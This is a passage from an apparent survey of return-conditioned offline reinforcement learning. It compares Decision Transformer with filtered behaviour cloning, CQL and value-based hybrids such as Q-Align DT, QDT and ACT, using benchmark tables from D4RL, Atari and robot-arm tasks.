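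Dropout had no consistent effect. It usually helped on the small kitchen dataset, hurt on Hopper and on a medium-sized AntMaze, and made no difference on a task where a robot arm pushes an object. The Hopper result is unsurprising, since the dataset is large and came from only two policies. The AntMaze result surprised them, because few of its episodes succeed, so they expected overfitting. They suggest that regularisation has to balance fitting a complicated conditional policy against generalising to commands that the data don't contain. Corollary 3 involves a similar trade-off between a large set of policies and a small one.

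Emmons and colleagues tested whether settings such as dropout and batch size can be chosen by the loss on held-out data, without running the policy, as should be possible if the problem is just supervised learning. They trained on 80% of each of the three kitchen datasets, once with dropout and small batches and once without dropout and with large batches. The held-out loss was related to the return, but the strength of the relationship varied so much between datasets that they don't recommend relying on the loss.

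A closer test compared networks of width 1,024 with dropout, 1,024 without dropout, and 256 without dropout, using five seeds on each dataset. The held-out loss was nearly identical for all three, but the returns differed by a factor of up to 1.4. Returns also kept rising after the loss had mostly levelled off.

They had expected the loss to explain the benefits of width and dropout, and they leave the discrepancy as an open problem. Both mechanisms described above could produce it. The average loss may hide errors on the command the operator gives, or the networks may differ most in states that are missing from both the training and held-out records. The experiment doesn't distinguish between them.

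A practical approach is to widen the network until performance stops improving, then try a little dropout, such as 10%. Training on fixed labels avoids the instability of Q-learning, but both of these steps, and the choice of target return, still need test runs.

### How closely behaviour follows the request

If a network underuses the requested return, its behaviour will hardly change when the operator changes the request. Yang and Zhang, whose test runs showed this on HalfCheetah, measure the problem as a root mean squared error:

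$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\big(\text{achieved}_j - \text{requested}_j\big)^2}$$

The targets run from the lowest to the highest D4RL return in steps of 100 points, and both quantities are normalised scores. Across the nine locomotion datasets, Decision Transformer's average error was 21.4. QT and QCS, which train a Decision Transformer to raise learned Q-values, had errors of 34.2 and 32.8, although their best scores were much higher than Decision Transformer's. Their training pushes the policy towards the highest-value action whatever return the operator requests, so a high score is weak evidence that the policy will produce the requested return.

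The error mixes two of the causes listed earlier, because no policy can be expected to follow a request for far more than its data support. Two reference points help to separate them. One is the error of a policy that always earns its best score and ignores the request. The other is the error of a policy that follows every request exactly up to its best score and earns that score for anything higher. On HalfCheetah, assuming targets spread evenly from 0 to 100, they are:

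| | Best score | Error if it ignored requests | Error if it followed them up to its best | Measured error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DT, medium | 42.6 | 29.8 | 25.1 | 29.2 |
| DT, medium-replay | 36.6 | 31.8 | 29.1 | 30.9 |
| DT, medium-expert | 86.8 | 46.8 | 2.8 | 19.8 |
| Q-Align DT, medium | 65.3 | 32.7 | 11.8 | 12.4 |
| Q-Align DT, medium-replay | 57.1 | 29.7 | 16.2 | 17.8 |
| Q-Align DT, medium-expert | 98.8 | 56.7 | 0.1 | 1.2 |

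On the medium data, Decision Transformer's error is almost what it would be if it ignored the requested return. Most of this error is unavoidable, because a policy that reaches only 42.6 has an error of at least 25. Chen and colleagues found that the network follows requested returns within the range of its data, but the reference points on the medium-replay data are too close together to test this.

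The medium-expert data are more informative because they contain expert episodes. A policy that could produce only the medium return, about 42, or the expert return, about 92, and switched between them at the midpoint, would have an error of about 19. Decision Transformer's error of 19.8 is close to this and is consistent with the two levels of return that Emmons and colleagues saw on Walker.

Q-Align DT is Yang and Zhang's remedy. It trains a Q-function alongside the policy and adds a check to the supervised loss:

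1. Predict an action for the recorded return-to-go and another for the same sequence with every return-to-go shifted by a random amount $\delta$.
2. Compare the Q-values of the two actions.
3. If $\delta$ is positive but the Q-value went down, or $\delta$ is negative but it went up, add the size of the difference to the loss. Otherwise add nothing.

The penalty applies only when the order is wrong, so it does not push the policy towards large and possibly mistaken Q-values. The Q-function learns from the actions the policy would take when conditioned on a return somewhat higher than the recorded one. Without this increase, the Q-function stays close to the values of the behaviour policy, which limits the policy's best return and guides it poorly when the requested return is low.

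The average error fell to 9.0, and the total score over the nine datasets was 856.9, against 685.4 for Decision Transformer. As the table shows, Q-Align DT followed requests almost exactly up to its best score. Its lower error therefore comes partly from better control and partly from the higher best score that the Q-function makes possible. A small convolutional layer that Yang and Zhang added to the attention mechanism also reduced the error, which was about 13 without it, but made little difference to the scores.

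Yang and Zhang also offer a theoretical explanation for the lower error. Requiring Q-values to rise with the request rules out many policies, which makes $|\Pi|$ in Corollary 3 smaller. But the bound depends on the fourth root of $\log|\Pi|$. With 100 actions and 100 levels of return, their result shrinks the bound by only about a fifth, which can't explain why the error fell by more than half.

The best evidence that requesting a return gives meaningful control over Q-Align DT comes from a task it had not trained on. The HalfCheetah body had to run at a specified speed, and the only way to control it was to request a return calculated from that speed by linear interpolation. Trained only on ordinary medium-expert data, Q-Align DT scored −142 (higher is better), compared with −765 for Decision Transformer. Methods trained on the speed task scored between −274 and −39.

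### Inside a small Decision Transformer

In *Decision Transformer Interpretability*, Joseph looked for the parts of a network that respond to the requested return. The agent has to reach a goal square on a small grid while obstacles move at random. Hitting a wall or an obstacle ends the episode with a reward of −1, and reaching the goal earns up to 1, less if it takes longer. The network was trained on data that a PPO agent generated while learning the task. It had one transformer layer with two attention heads and read only the current return-to-go and state.

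The achieved return rose with the requested return along an S-shaped curve. It was accurate for requests of −1, 0 and about 0.9 but not in between, though the training data contained no returns between −1 and 0 and few small positive ones. The network had learned a different behaviour for each of these three requests. For a request of 0.9, it avoided the obstacles and went to the goal. For 0, it avoided both the obstacles and the goal until time ran out. For −1, it avoided the goal but not the obstacles.

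Joseph then disabled parts of the network one at a time. Without one attention head, the agent walked into obstacles even when asked for a return of 0.9. Without the other, it entered the goal from above when asked for −1, and without the feedforward layer it entered from the left. So the network had learned several narrow rules that depended on the direction of approach, rather than a single rule of the form "avoid the goal if the requested return is low".

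Early versions of the network avoided the goal as well as the obstacles. The environment encodes an obstacle as 6 and the goal as 8, and the network received these as plain quantities, which made the two look similar. Joseph fixed this by training the network more often on the last step of each episode. This is a small case of the imbalance described above, since the deciding step is one of many in an episode. Joseph describes the analysis as a proof of concept, not rigorous evidence, and a single-layer network on one task may not resemble larger models.

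### Good experience that agents don't reproduce

Agents that gather their own data can also fail to learn from it. Berseth (2025), in *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, proposes a way to tell whether an agent hasn't found good behaviour or has found it and failed to learn it. The method compares the learned policy's average return with the best returns the agent has already earned. In a deterministic environment, "best" can mean the single best episode, because replaying its actions would earn the same return again. For other environments Berseth averages the top 5% of episodes, either over the whole of training or only among recent ones. The gap is

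$$\frac{\text{best experience} - \text{learned policy}}{\text{best experience} - \text{initial policy}}$$

An agent that starts with a return of 0, has had episodes with a return of 100 and now averages 32 has a gap of (100 − 32) / (100 − 0) = 0.68. A large gap suggests that the agent is failing to learn from its experience, and a small gap suggests that it lacks good experience to learn from.

Berseth ran two standard algorithms, the deep Q-network and PPO, with four seeds each. The tasks included Atari games, simplified versions of them called MinAtar, the survival game Craftax and control of simulated bodies. The agents' best experience was typically two to three times as good as the learned policy. On five Atari games chosen to represent the full set, both algorithms' policies achieved only a little over 30% of the best experience. The figure was similar for recent episodes, so the good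 experience did not all come from early in training. More training didn't close the gap.

The gap was small on HalfCheetah, but on Montezuma's Revenge, a game known for being hard to explore, the learned policy's score stayed near zero even though the agent regularly had much better episodes.

Two common ways to improve agents made the gap larger:

- *Exploration bonuses.* Berseth added random network distillation, which gives extra reward for reaching unfamiliar states. Returns rose, but the best episodes improved more than the policy did.
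- *Larger networks.* On the Atari game BattleZone, an 18-layer network had a much larger gap than the usual 3-layer one. On HalfCheetah, the gap grew as Berseth increased the depth from 4 to 256 layers.

Berseth concludes that optimisation often limits these agents more than exploration does. The top-5% measure exaggerates this limit when returns vary by chance. If a policy's returns followed an exponential distribution, the best 5% would average four times the mean, even if the policy were optimal. Comparing an agent with its luckiest episodes is then the same mistake as requesting a return that only luck can produce.

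Berseth also tested deterministic MinAtar games, where luck can't explain a good episode, and the gap remained. But the deep Q-network takes some random actions while it learns. When Berseth switched these off, the policy did well on the MinAtar versions of Breakout and Space Invaders, and on Breakout it came close to the top 5%. So at least part of the gap in those two games came from exploration noise, not a failure to learn.

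None of Berseth's agents was return-conditioned, but the measure is closely related to these methods. The average of the top 5% is the average return of the episodes that filtered behaviour cloning would keep at that threshold. In a deterministic environment, a perfectly fitted policy conditioned on the best recorded return would achieve it, so its gap would be zero. Berseth's results therefore suggest how much could be gained by imitating good episodes directly, at least in tasks with little randomness.

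These results don't show that a return-conditioned network would achieve this gain. If the gap comes mainly from bootstrapping, fixed labels should help. If it comes from fitting one network to data that keep changing, an online return-conditioned agent has the same problem. PPO bootstraps much less than the deep Q-network but had a similar gap, so bootstrapping is probably not the whole explanation. Applying Berseth's measure to an online return-conditioned agent would require only a log of its returns.

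### Values, policies and unfamiliar states

The case for return conditioning rests partly on the idea that value estimation is the weak point of offline reinforcement learning. Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) tested this idea in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?*, using methods that first train a value function and then derive a policy from it, a step called *policy extraction*. They varied the amount of data for each step separately to see which one limited performance.

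They compared three kinds of policy extraction. Advantage-weighted regression is the weighted form of cloning described in the previous section. DDPG+BC adjusts the policy's action in the direction that raises the Q-value, with a cloning term that keeps it near the data. Sampling draws several actions from a behaviour clone and picks the one with the highest Q-value. Some of their results, averaged over all the data sizes and eight seeds, were:

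| Task and value method | Weighted cloning | DDPG+BC | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large AntMaze with goals, contrastive learning | 37 | 58 | 51 |
| Cheetah on exploratory data, one-step values | 78 | 131 | 89 |
| Large AntMaze, IQL | 12 | 17 | 24 |
| Hopper, IQL | 53 | 52 | 43 |

DDPG+BC matched or beat weighted cloning in 15 of 16 settings. The extraction method often mattered more than the value-learning method, so weighted cloning left much of the information in the value function unused.

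Park and colleagues also found that the policies were often already close to the best possible on states like those in the data, and that most of the shortfall in performance came from states the agent met only when it ran. They recommend collecting data that cover more states, even if the recorded behaviour is worse, and using the value function to improve the policy while the agent runs.

They didn't test return-conditioned policies, but both findings are relevant to them. Of the three kinds of extraction, weighted cloning is the most similar to return conditioning, since both fit recorded actions by supervised learning and differ in how they favour the good ones. If weighted cloning makes poor use of an explicit value function, a policy is unlikely to gain more from a single return for each episode. Avoiding value estimation also doesn't help in unfamiliar states, where the network's output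 depends on how it generalises. This dependence on generalisation supports one of the two explanations for Emmons and colleagues' kitchen result, in which networks with equal held-out losses earned different returns.

Later work agrees that extraction matters but disagrees about how best to do it. Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, argue for sampling. They train a behaviour clone without value information, freeze it, and use a separately trained Q-function to select among its proposed actions at run time. On 30 goal-reaching tasks from the OGBench suite, this raised the average success rate with IQL from 48% to 68%. Even plain Q-learning worked well for selecting actions, because the clone rarely proposes the unfamiliar actions whose values Q-learning overestimates.

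They also measured how far trained policies stray from the data. They marked out a region that should contain about 95% of a behaviour clone's actions and counted how many of each policy's actions fell outside it. The share was 6.8% for the clone itself, 16.8% for a policy trained in the manner of DDPG+BC, and 31.3% for one trained by weighted cloning. *QPILOTS* (2026) also starts from Park and colleagues' observation and uses the value function to steer the policy's actions at run time.

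In Park and colleagues' experiments, sampling usually did worse than DDPG+BC. The later studies used different tasks and networks, so the disagreement may be due to how well the clone represents the data. Choosing among the clone's samples by Q-value can only find a good action if the clone sometimes samples one.

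## Decision Transformer against simpler and value-based methods

Decision Transformer (DT) differs from plain behaviour cloning by taking the return as an input and using a transformer to read a stretch of history. Simpler methods leave out one or both of these features. Filtered behaviour cloning uses returns only to choose which episodes to copy, and a two-layer network can take the return as an input while seeing only the current state. Comparing DT with these methods shows how much of its performance comes from the transformer. Comparing it with value-based methods, mainly conservative Q-learning (CQL), shows what a policy gains or loses by avoiding bootstrapping.

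### The original results

In 2021, Chen and colleagues reported that Decision Transformer averaged 74.7 over the nine D4RL locomotion datasets, against 63.9 for CQL and 46.4 for behaviour cloning. They took the CQL scores from the CQL paper, which used an older version of the datasets. When Emmons and colleagues reran CQL on the newer version, it averaged 80.6, putting it ahead of Decision Transformer. On Hopper's medium-replay data, the CQL score rose from 48.6 to 97.8.

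The Atari results used 1% of the recordings and three runs per game:

| | DT | Same transformer, no return input | Cloning the top 10% | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 267.5 | 138.9 | 28.5 | 211.1 |
| Qbert | 15.4 | 17.3 | 6.6 | 104.2 |
| Pong | 106.1 | 85.2 | 2.5 | 111.9 |
| Seaquest | 2.5 | 2.1 | 1.1 | 1.7 |

The return input helped on Breakout and perhaps on Pong, although the Breakout scores varied by nearly 100 points between runs. History mattered more, since cutting DT's context to a single step lowered its scores on both games well below those it got without the return input. Filtered cloning did badly here, probably because a tenth of the data is only 50,000 screens, which is very little for a network that learns from images.

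Their third test, Key-to-Door, is a small grid world with three rooms in a row. The first contains a key, the second is empty, and the third has a door that pays 1 point if the agent picked up the key. All the training episodes consisted of random actions. Success rates were:

| Training episodes | DT | Cloning the successful episodes | CQL | Cloning everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 71.8% | 69.9% | 13.1% | 1.4% |
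| 10,000 | 94.6% | 95.1% | 13.3% | 1.6% |

CQL has to pass the reward back through every step in the empty room, whereas the return label links the key directly to the outcome. Filtered cloning uses the same label and did as well as DT, so the advantage over CQL didn't come from the transformer. The task doesn't need memory, because walking to the door is right whether or not the agent remembers picking up the key.

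### A two-layer network with the return as input

Emmons and colleagues tested whether the transformer was necessary by giving the return to an ordinary two-layer network. These are average scores on the locomotion datasets, with DT's taken from Chen and colleagues:

| | Medium | Medium-replay | Medium-expert | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 56.9 | 26.9 | 71.7 | 51.8 |
| Filtered cloning, top 10% | 58.1 | 59.7 | 104.3 | 74.0 |
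| Two-layer network with return | 57.8 | 57.4 | 100.0 | 71.7 |
| Decision Transformer | 61.4 | 62.0 | 100.8 | 74.7 |
| CQL, rerun | 65.5 | 77.1 | 99.1 | 80.6 |

Using returns in any form adds about 20 points to the score of plain behaviour cloning, and the transformer adds at most 3 more. CQL's lead comes mostly from the medium-replay data, which mix many levels of skill.

The methods differed more on AntMaze. Filtered cloning, which here copied every successful episode, averaged 41.4. The two-layer network conditioned on reward averaged 25.6, DT 19.8 and plain cloning 16.7. On the four larger mazes, DT scored 1 or less, while filtered cloning scored between 28 and 42. A perfectly fitted DT would do about as well as filtered cloning, so the gap probably comes from fitting. Few episodes succeed, so a network that ignores the return has only a slightly higher training loss.

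Conditioning on reward can also make a policy much worse than plain cloning. On the human demonstrations of Franka Kitchen, plain cloning scored 51.5 and the reward-conditioned network scored 1.0. The same network scored 54.0 when conditioned on a state in which all the subtasks were complete.

On data from a policy that acts at random, CQL averaged 10.1, while DT and the two-layer network each averaged about 4. Bootstrapping can produce some improvement from such data, though a score of 10 is still poor.

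CQL's results depend heavily on who runs it. Its published average on AntMaze is 50.6, but Emmons and colleagues got 11.4 using open-source code and the CQL developers' settings. On Franka Kitchen, the published average is 48.2 and theirs is 18.9. When CQL does badly in a single comparison, the implementation may be partly responsible.

### When each method wins

*When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, by Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues, is the broadest comparison of DT, CQL and plain behaviour cloning. First posted in 2023, it appeared at the ICLR conference in 2024. The researchers varied one property of the data or task at a time and averaged five runs for each setting. DT read 20 steps of history on D4RL and only the current step on Robomimic. Some of the main results, as normalised scores for locomotion and the mazes and as success rates in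 per cent for the robot arm, were:

| | DT | CQL | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locomotion, reward at every step | 77.5 | 83.6 | 38.7 |
| Locomotion, all reward at the last step | 76.6 | 40.8 | 38.7 |
| Humanoid body, reward at every step | 43.2 | 55.8 | 17.0 |
| Point maze, reward only at the goal | 6.7 | 19.9 | – |
| Robot arm, data from a partly trained agent | 88.2 | 30.0 | 57.2 |
| Robot arm, data from one skilled operator | 83.1 | 45.6 | 91.3 |
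| Robot arm, data from operators of mixed skill | 72.2 | 26.5 | 79.6 |

#### Sparse reward

For the second row, Bhargava and colleagues moved each episode's total reward to its last step and left the states and actions unchanged. CQL's score fell by half, while DT's barely changed. They suggest that, as in Key-to-Door, CQL does worse because it has to carry the reward back over many more steps.

Besides making the reward sparse, however, the change makes the last reward depend on the whole episode, so two episodes can end in the same state with very different rewards. A Q-function that takes only the state and action as input can't predict such a reward, and Bhargava and colleagues acknowledge that the change may break the assumption that the state contains everything relevant. The point maze avoids this problem because its reward depends only on where the agent is. CQL did better than DT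 in the maze with both sparse and dense rewards, though the maze also requires stitching, which favours CQL.

CQL's results also vary between teams when the reward is moved to the last step. On three Hopper datasets changed in this way, CQL scored between 2 and 9 in the earlier tests by Chen and colleagues, and between 42 and 83 in those by Bhargava and colleagues. Both teams found that moving the reward hardly changed DT's scores.

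#### Data quality

To study data quality, Bhargava and colleagues sorted the locomotion episodes by return and trained on only the best or the worst. With the best episodes, CQL reached its highest score on about 5% of the data, while DT needed about 20%. Adding more of the poorer episodes sometimes made CQL worse but never DT. Starting from the worst episodes of the medium-replay data, DT improved about a third faster than CQL.

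They also doubled the size of some datasets by adding random behaviour. DT's and CQL's scores fell by less than 10% on average, and plain cloning's generally fell the most. CQL's results varied widely, though. It lost nearly all of its score on one robot-arm task and almost doubled it on another. As described earlier, CQL also held up better than DT when the data were poor and heavy noise disturbed the agent's actions.

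#### Human data and long tasks

Plain behaviour cloning did best on nearly all the human demonstrations. Even with data from the least skilled operators, it succeeded in 59.5% of attempts, against 52.4% for DT and 5.8% for CQL. These demonstrations end with a fixed reward, so the return is almost no help in telling which of them were good.

On the tasks recorded by a skilled operator, cloning also held up best as the tasks got longer. On the longest task, transporting an object, cloning succeeded 29% of the time, DT 1% and CQL never. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of random data, DT did best.

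#### Separating the return from the transformer

An appendix to the same study comes closest to isolating the transformer's contribution. Bhargava and colleagues trained a transformer that saw only the current state, with no return and no history, and compared its success rates with those of an ordinary cloning network and of DT:

| | Ordinary network, no return | Transformer, no return | Transformer with return (DT) |
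|---|---|---|---|
| Square, skilled operator | 78.7 | 52.0 | 53.3 |
| Transport, skilled operator | 29.3 | 0.0 | 1.3 |
| Lift, partly trained agent | 65.3 | 77.9 | 96.0 |
| Can, partly trained agent | 64.7 | 48.7 | 92.8 |

Adding the return raised success by 18 points on Lift and 44 on Can, where the data mix good and bad episodes, and by about 1 point on the human data. Without history as input, replacing the ordinary network with a transformer helped on Lift and hurt on the other three.

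DT therefore beat plain cloning mainly where some episodes were much better than others. Filtered cloning is designed for that situation, but the study's main tables don't include it. The team did test cloning on only the best episodes in its data-quality experiment, where performance peaked when cloning used the best 20% to 40%.

### Filtered cloning on the sparse tasks

Omori, Dong and Ross (2025), in *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, repeated the sparse-reward tests with filtered cloning added. On locomotion they kept the 10% of episodes with the highest returns. On the robot-arm tasks they kept the successful episodes, which were 244 of 1,500 for lifting a cube (Lift) and 716 of 3,900 for moving a can (Can). They also trained a DT on the same filtered data. Each score is an average of five runs:

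| | Filtered cloning | DT | DT on filtered data | CQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 60.8 | 63.1 | 60.2 | 43.9 |
| Medium-replay | 69.4 | 58.8 | 60.5 | 49.0 |
| Medium-expert | 104.6 | 104.3 | 98.0 | 29.4 |
| All nine locomotion datasets | 78.2 | 75.4 | 72.9 | 40.8 |
| Lift, success rate | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| Can, success rate | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.00 |
| Both arm tasks | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.30 |

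Filtered cloning beat DT on seven of the nine locomotion datasets and on both arm tasks, with about half as many weights and about a third of the training time. Omori and colleagues explain the similar scores by noting that, if the state contains everything relevant and the reward comes only at the end, the return input only marks which episodes are good. Filtering does the same before training. This agrees with the earlier formulas, in which a perfectly fitted DT and a filtered clone compute nearly the same policy at a high return.

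The evidence that filtered cloning is better than DT, rather than equal to it, is weak. Scores varied between runs by 10 to 20 points on several Hopper and Walker datasets. If the reported spreads are standard deviations over the five runs, the overall lead of 2.8 points has a standard error of about 1.8. Most of the lead comes from Hopper's medium-replay data, where filtered cloning scored 93.5 and DT 71.6. Bhargava and colleagues had got 82.2 with DT in the same test. Using their overall DT average of 76.6 would cut the lead to 1.6 points.

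DT did better on the medium datasets, but only because of Hopper, where it scored 73.4 against 61.1. A single policy produced each medium dataset, so the best tenth of the episodes is probably not much better than the rest, and filtering discards nine tenths of the data for little gain. DT trained on filtered data did worse overall than DT trained on all of it, which suggests it learns something useful from mediocre episodes.

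The arm experiments don't test whether a transformer's memory helps. Following the earlier study, Omori and colleagues gave DT a context length of 1, so it saw only the current return and state. All of the tasks also represent the state as numbers such as joint angles, not as images. Omori and colleagues therefore limit their conclusion to robotic tasks of this kind.

Earlier comparisons also found filtered cloning and DT close. Chen and colleagues reported averages of 56.7 for cloning the top 10% of episodes and 56.1 for DT, over six locomotion datasets and two for a simple reaching task. Emmons and colleagues' averages were 74.0 for filtered cloning and 74.7 for DT. Filtered cloning is therefore about as good as DT on these benchmarks and takes considerably less compute. Each method has one number to choose, which is the share of episodes to keep for filtered cloning and the return to request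 for DT.

### Later comparisons on a walking robot and a robot arm

Two more recent papers test DT on robots without including filtered cloning. Caunhye and Jeewa (2025), in *A Comparison Between Decision Transformers and Traditional Offline Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, used four datasets for Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, with four runs each. For their sparse version they gave the top 25% of episodes a return of 1 and the rest a return of 0. Averaged over the datasets, the scores of DT, CQL and implicit Q-learning (IQL) were:

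| | DT | CQL | IQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward | 97.2 | 105.4 | 110.6 |
| Top 25% marked as successes | 98.5 | 96.9 | 83.3 |

In Caunhye and Jeewa's tests, the value-based methods did better than Decision Transformer with ordinary reward, as CQL did in Bhargava and colleagues' locomotion tests. With sparse reward, CQL lost 8% of its score, compared with half in Bhargava and colleagues' tests. Tuning may explain part of the difference, because Caunhye and Jeewa took CQL's settings from a paper that had used this sparse setup, after their own search for settings gave worse and less consistent results.

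On the medium-expert data, DT scored 90.2 with the true returns and 120.6 with the binary ones, which carry less information. It scored 88.0 on the medium data alone, so with true returns it seems to have performed at about the medium level even though half the data came from an expert. The binary label fixes this by picking out the top 25% of the data for DT. A clone trained on the same 25% might have matched the 120.6, but this wasn't tested. DT's scores varied much less between runs than those of the other two methods, which is useful when an operator can train a policy only once.

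Gajewski, Żurek and colleagues (2026), in *Goal-Conditioned Decision Transformer for Multi-Goal Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested a simulated robot arm that has to reach a different goal in each episode. They add the desired goal and the currently achieved one to each state that DT reads. The training data are 1 million steps from an expert agent. They compare DT with behaviour cloning and with TQC+HER, a value-based method that learns online and relabels failed attempts with the goals they happened to reach. Success rates were:

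| | DT | Behaviour cloning | TQC+HER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push, dense reward | 99.5 | 95.9 | 98.7 |
| Pick and place, dense reward | 98.9 | 97.9 | 98.7 |
| Push, sparse reward | 95.0 | 94.6 | 99.5 |
| Pick and place, sparse reward | 97.8 | 94.9 | 77.0 |

DT scores 0.4 to 3.6 points higher than cloning. With three runs and no reported spread, it is hard to tell whether the smaller differences are real. Cloning also works well when all the data come from an expert, so DT has little room to improve on it here.

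Mixed data would be a better test. When Gajewski and colleagues replaced three quarters of the expert data with random behaviour, DT still succeeded more than 80% of the time. They don't report how cloning did on the same data. Random episodes usually earn low returns, so filtering by return could probably remove most of them.

They also report that DT trained in 80 minutes and TQC+HER in 240. The comparison favours DT because DT's training data came from a TQC agent, which also had to be trained.

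### Where history matters

Access to past steps, the usual argument for a transformer, adds little on the locomotion tasks because the state already includes positions and velocities. Bhargava and colleagues found that giving DT more than one step of history didn't help on D4RL overall. Hopper's medium data may be an exception, since the score rose from 67.6 with 10 steps to 85.5 with 60, although it varied by up to 10 points between runs. On Atari, where the network's only input is images of the screen, the score was highest with 64 steps of history.

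A policy can use history without a transformer. Siebenborn, Belousov and colleagues (2022), in *How Crucial is Transformer in Decision Transformer?*, kept the returns, states and actions as inputs but replaced the transformer with an LSTM, an older kind of network that reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a memory forward. They tested both on balancing pendulums, with data from an expert. One task was the Furuta pendulum, which a motor keeps upright by swinging a horizontal arm:

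| | Expert data | DT | LSTM version | Behaviour cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum on a cart, simulated | 1,000 | 455 | 985 | 62 |
| Furuta pendulum, simulated | 5.95 | 0.46 | 5.93 | 1.82 |
| Furuta pendulum, real hardware | 5.95 | 0.38 | 5.98 | 5.96 |

The LSTM version balanced all three pendulums, while DT failed on both Furuta pendulums. In simulation the LSTM version also did much better than cloning, which sees only the current state, but on the real pendulum cloning was just as good. Siebenborn and colleagues didn't retune DT's default settings for pendulums, so a better-tuned DT might do better. Still, the result shows that the benefit of reading a sequence doesn't depend on the transformer.

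Changing the target return had no visible effect on either network. In both balancing tasks the recorded returns are almost identical, so the networks could learn little from them about what the target means. The transformer also took about twice as long as the LSTM to choose an action, but both took less than the 4 milliseconds available on the real pendulum.

### One model for many tasks

A stronger case for the transformer comes from training one network on many tasks. *Multi-Game Decision Transformers* (Lee, Nachum and colleagues, 2022) trained a single model on 41 Atari games. The 4.1 billion steps of data came from deep Q-networks at every stage of their training and included both beginner and expert play. The model samples its own target returns, as described earlier, so nobody has to choose one for each game.

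Lee and colleagues measured performance with the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the games' scores so that a few extreme games don't dominate. Their largest model, with 200 million weights, scored 126% of human level, while the training data averaged 101%. Separate agents trained on one game each did better than the large model. Performance rose steadily from 10 million to 200 million weights, and a 40-million-weight model averaged 95% over five runs. The largest model took eight days to train on 64 of Google's TPU chips, and they trained it only once.

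Some of the comparisons isolate particular parts of the method:

- *The return.* DT beat the same transformer without the return input in 31 of the 41 games.
- *Filtering.* Cloning improved when they trained it on the top 10% of episodes, but a DT of the same size trained on all the data did better still. This is the opposite of the result on sparse locomotion tasks.
- *New games.* They held out five games and then fine-tuned on 1% of the data for each. The pretrained DT did better than a pretrained CQL and several other kinds of pretraining, and larger DTs adapted better.

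A likely explanation for the model's advantage is that a large network can learn visual features and skills from poor episodes as well as good ones, and that 41 games provide enough data to make the extra size worthwhile. The advantage doesn't come from a long memory, because the model reads only four frames of history. Bhargava and colleagues' results with a small amount of data fit the explanation based on size. On four Atari games, increasing the layers from 6 to 64 didn't reliably help, while five times as much data raised the average score 2.5-fold.

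Lee and colleagues also found that CQL didn't improve as its network grew to about 120 million weights, and that larger versions got sharply worse when fine-tuned on new games. They attributed this to the instability of bootstrapping in large networks. However, their CQL used a convolutional network instead of a transformer, so the comparison changes both the learning method and the architecture.

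*Offline Q-Learning on Diverse Multi-Task Data Both Scales And Generalizes* (2022) tested this on 40 Atari games. On mostly poor data, supervised methods, including return-conditioned ones, performed badly, while offline Q-learning did substantially better than the behaviour in its dataset. Even on near-optimal data, Q-learning models with as few as 100 million weights beat supervised models with 200 million. The poor scaling that Lee and colleagues saw therefore came from their version of CQL, not from value-based learning in general.

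## Adding value estimates back

Value-based methods can combine parts of different episodes and average out luck, while return-conditioned methods train on fixed labels and work better when rewards are delayed. Since 2022, researchers have built hybrids that keep the return-conditioned sequence model and add a learned value function, often called a *critic*. The critic's estimates can replace the policy's training labels, add a term to the policy's loss, or be used to choose among the policy's proposed actions at run time.

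### Values as labels

Yamagata, Khalil and Santos-Rodríguez (2022), in *Q-learning Decision Transformer*, leave Decision Transformer (DT) unchanged and correct its training data. Their method, QDT, has three steps:

1. Train conservative Q-learning (CQL) on the dataset, and compute the value $\hat V(s)$ of each state under the policy that CQL learns.
2. Work backwards through each episode, replacing the returns-to-go with

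$$R_{t-1} = r_{t-1} + \max\{R_t,\; \hat V(s_t)\}$$

3. Train an ordinary DT on the new labels.

This rule is nearly the same as the relabelling rule of Liu and colleagues, except that it uses a learned value instead of the highest recorded label. It corrects the labels in the junction example in the same way. CQL is designed to underestimate values, so a value above the recorded label usually means that the recorded agent acted badly afterwards.

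QDT worked on small problems. Yamagata and colleagues trained it on 100 random episodes from a 6-by-6 grid, after removing a near-optimal one, and it scored 42.2, against 40.0 for CQL and 15.9 for DT. On three of D4RL's point mazes, with reward only at the goal, it scored 57, 13 and 31, which was higher than DT but lower than CQL's 95, 42 and 50. One reason for the gap with CQL was that CQL discounts future reward and the return labels didn't, so CQL's value estimates seldom exceeded the labels. Discounting the labels as well raised QDT's scores to 83, 49 and 62, though the largest maze needed a different discount factor.

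QDT didn't improve on DT on the locomotion datasets. It averaged 53.6 over the medium and medium-replay data, compared with 55.6 for DT and 70.7 for CQL in the same tests. On Walker's medium-replay data, when all the reward came at the last step, QDT scored 29.6 and DT scored 51.6. CQL overestimated the value of most states there, and the relabelling copied those errors into the labels.

Gao, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *ACT*, replace the return with the advantage:

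1. Learn $Q$ and $V$ by bootstrapping on recorded transitions only. Both are fitted to $r + \gamma V(s')$, but $V$ uses expectile regression, which can lean towards the better outcomes. Then freeze them.
2. Label every step with its estimated advantage, in the simplest version $Q(s_t,a_t) - V(s_t)$.
3. Train a transformer to predict the action from the states, the earlier actions and the current advantage.
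4. Train a small network to predict the highest advantage in the data at each state, and use its output as the request at every step of a run.

The operator therefore doesn't have to choose a target return, and the program doesn't have to subtract rewards from it. In the long-shot bandit, the average value is 0.5, so the safe action has an advantage of +0.4 and the gamble has −0.4. Conditioning on the highest advantage therefore selects the safe action.

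Gao and colleagues also use an estimator that adds up the recorded rewards to the end of the episode and subtracts $V(s_t)$. It would give a winning gamble +0.5, again crediting the action for luck, so they choose the estimator to suit the task. With the simple difference, ACT made the 128 tile in every game of 2048, ahead of DT and ESPER. With the full-episode estimator, it averaged 81.7 on four locomotion datasets with delayed reward, ahead of implicit Q-learning (IQL) at 62.7 and CQL at 13.4, but behind plain DT at 88.0.

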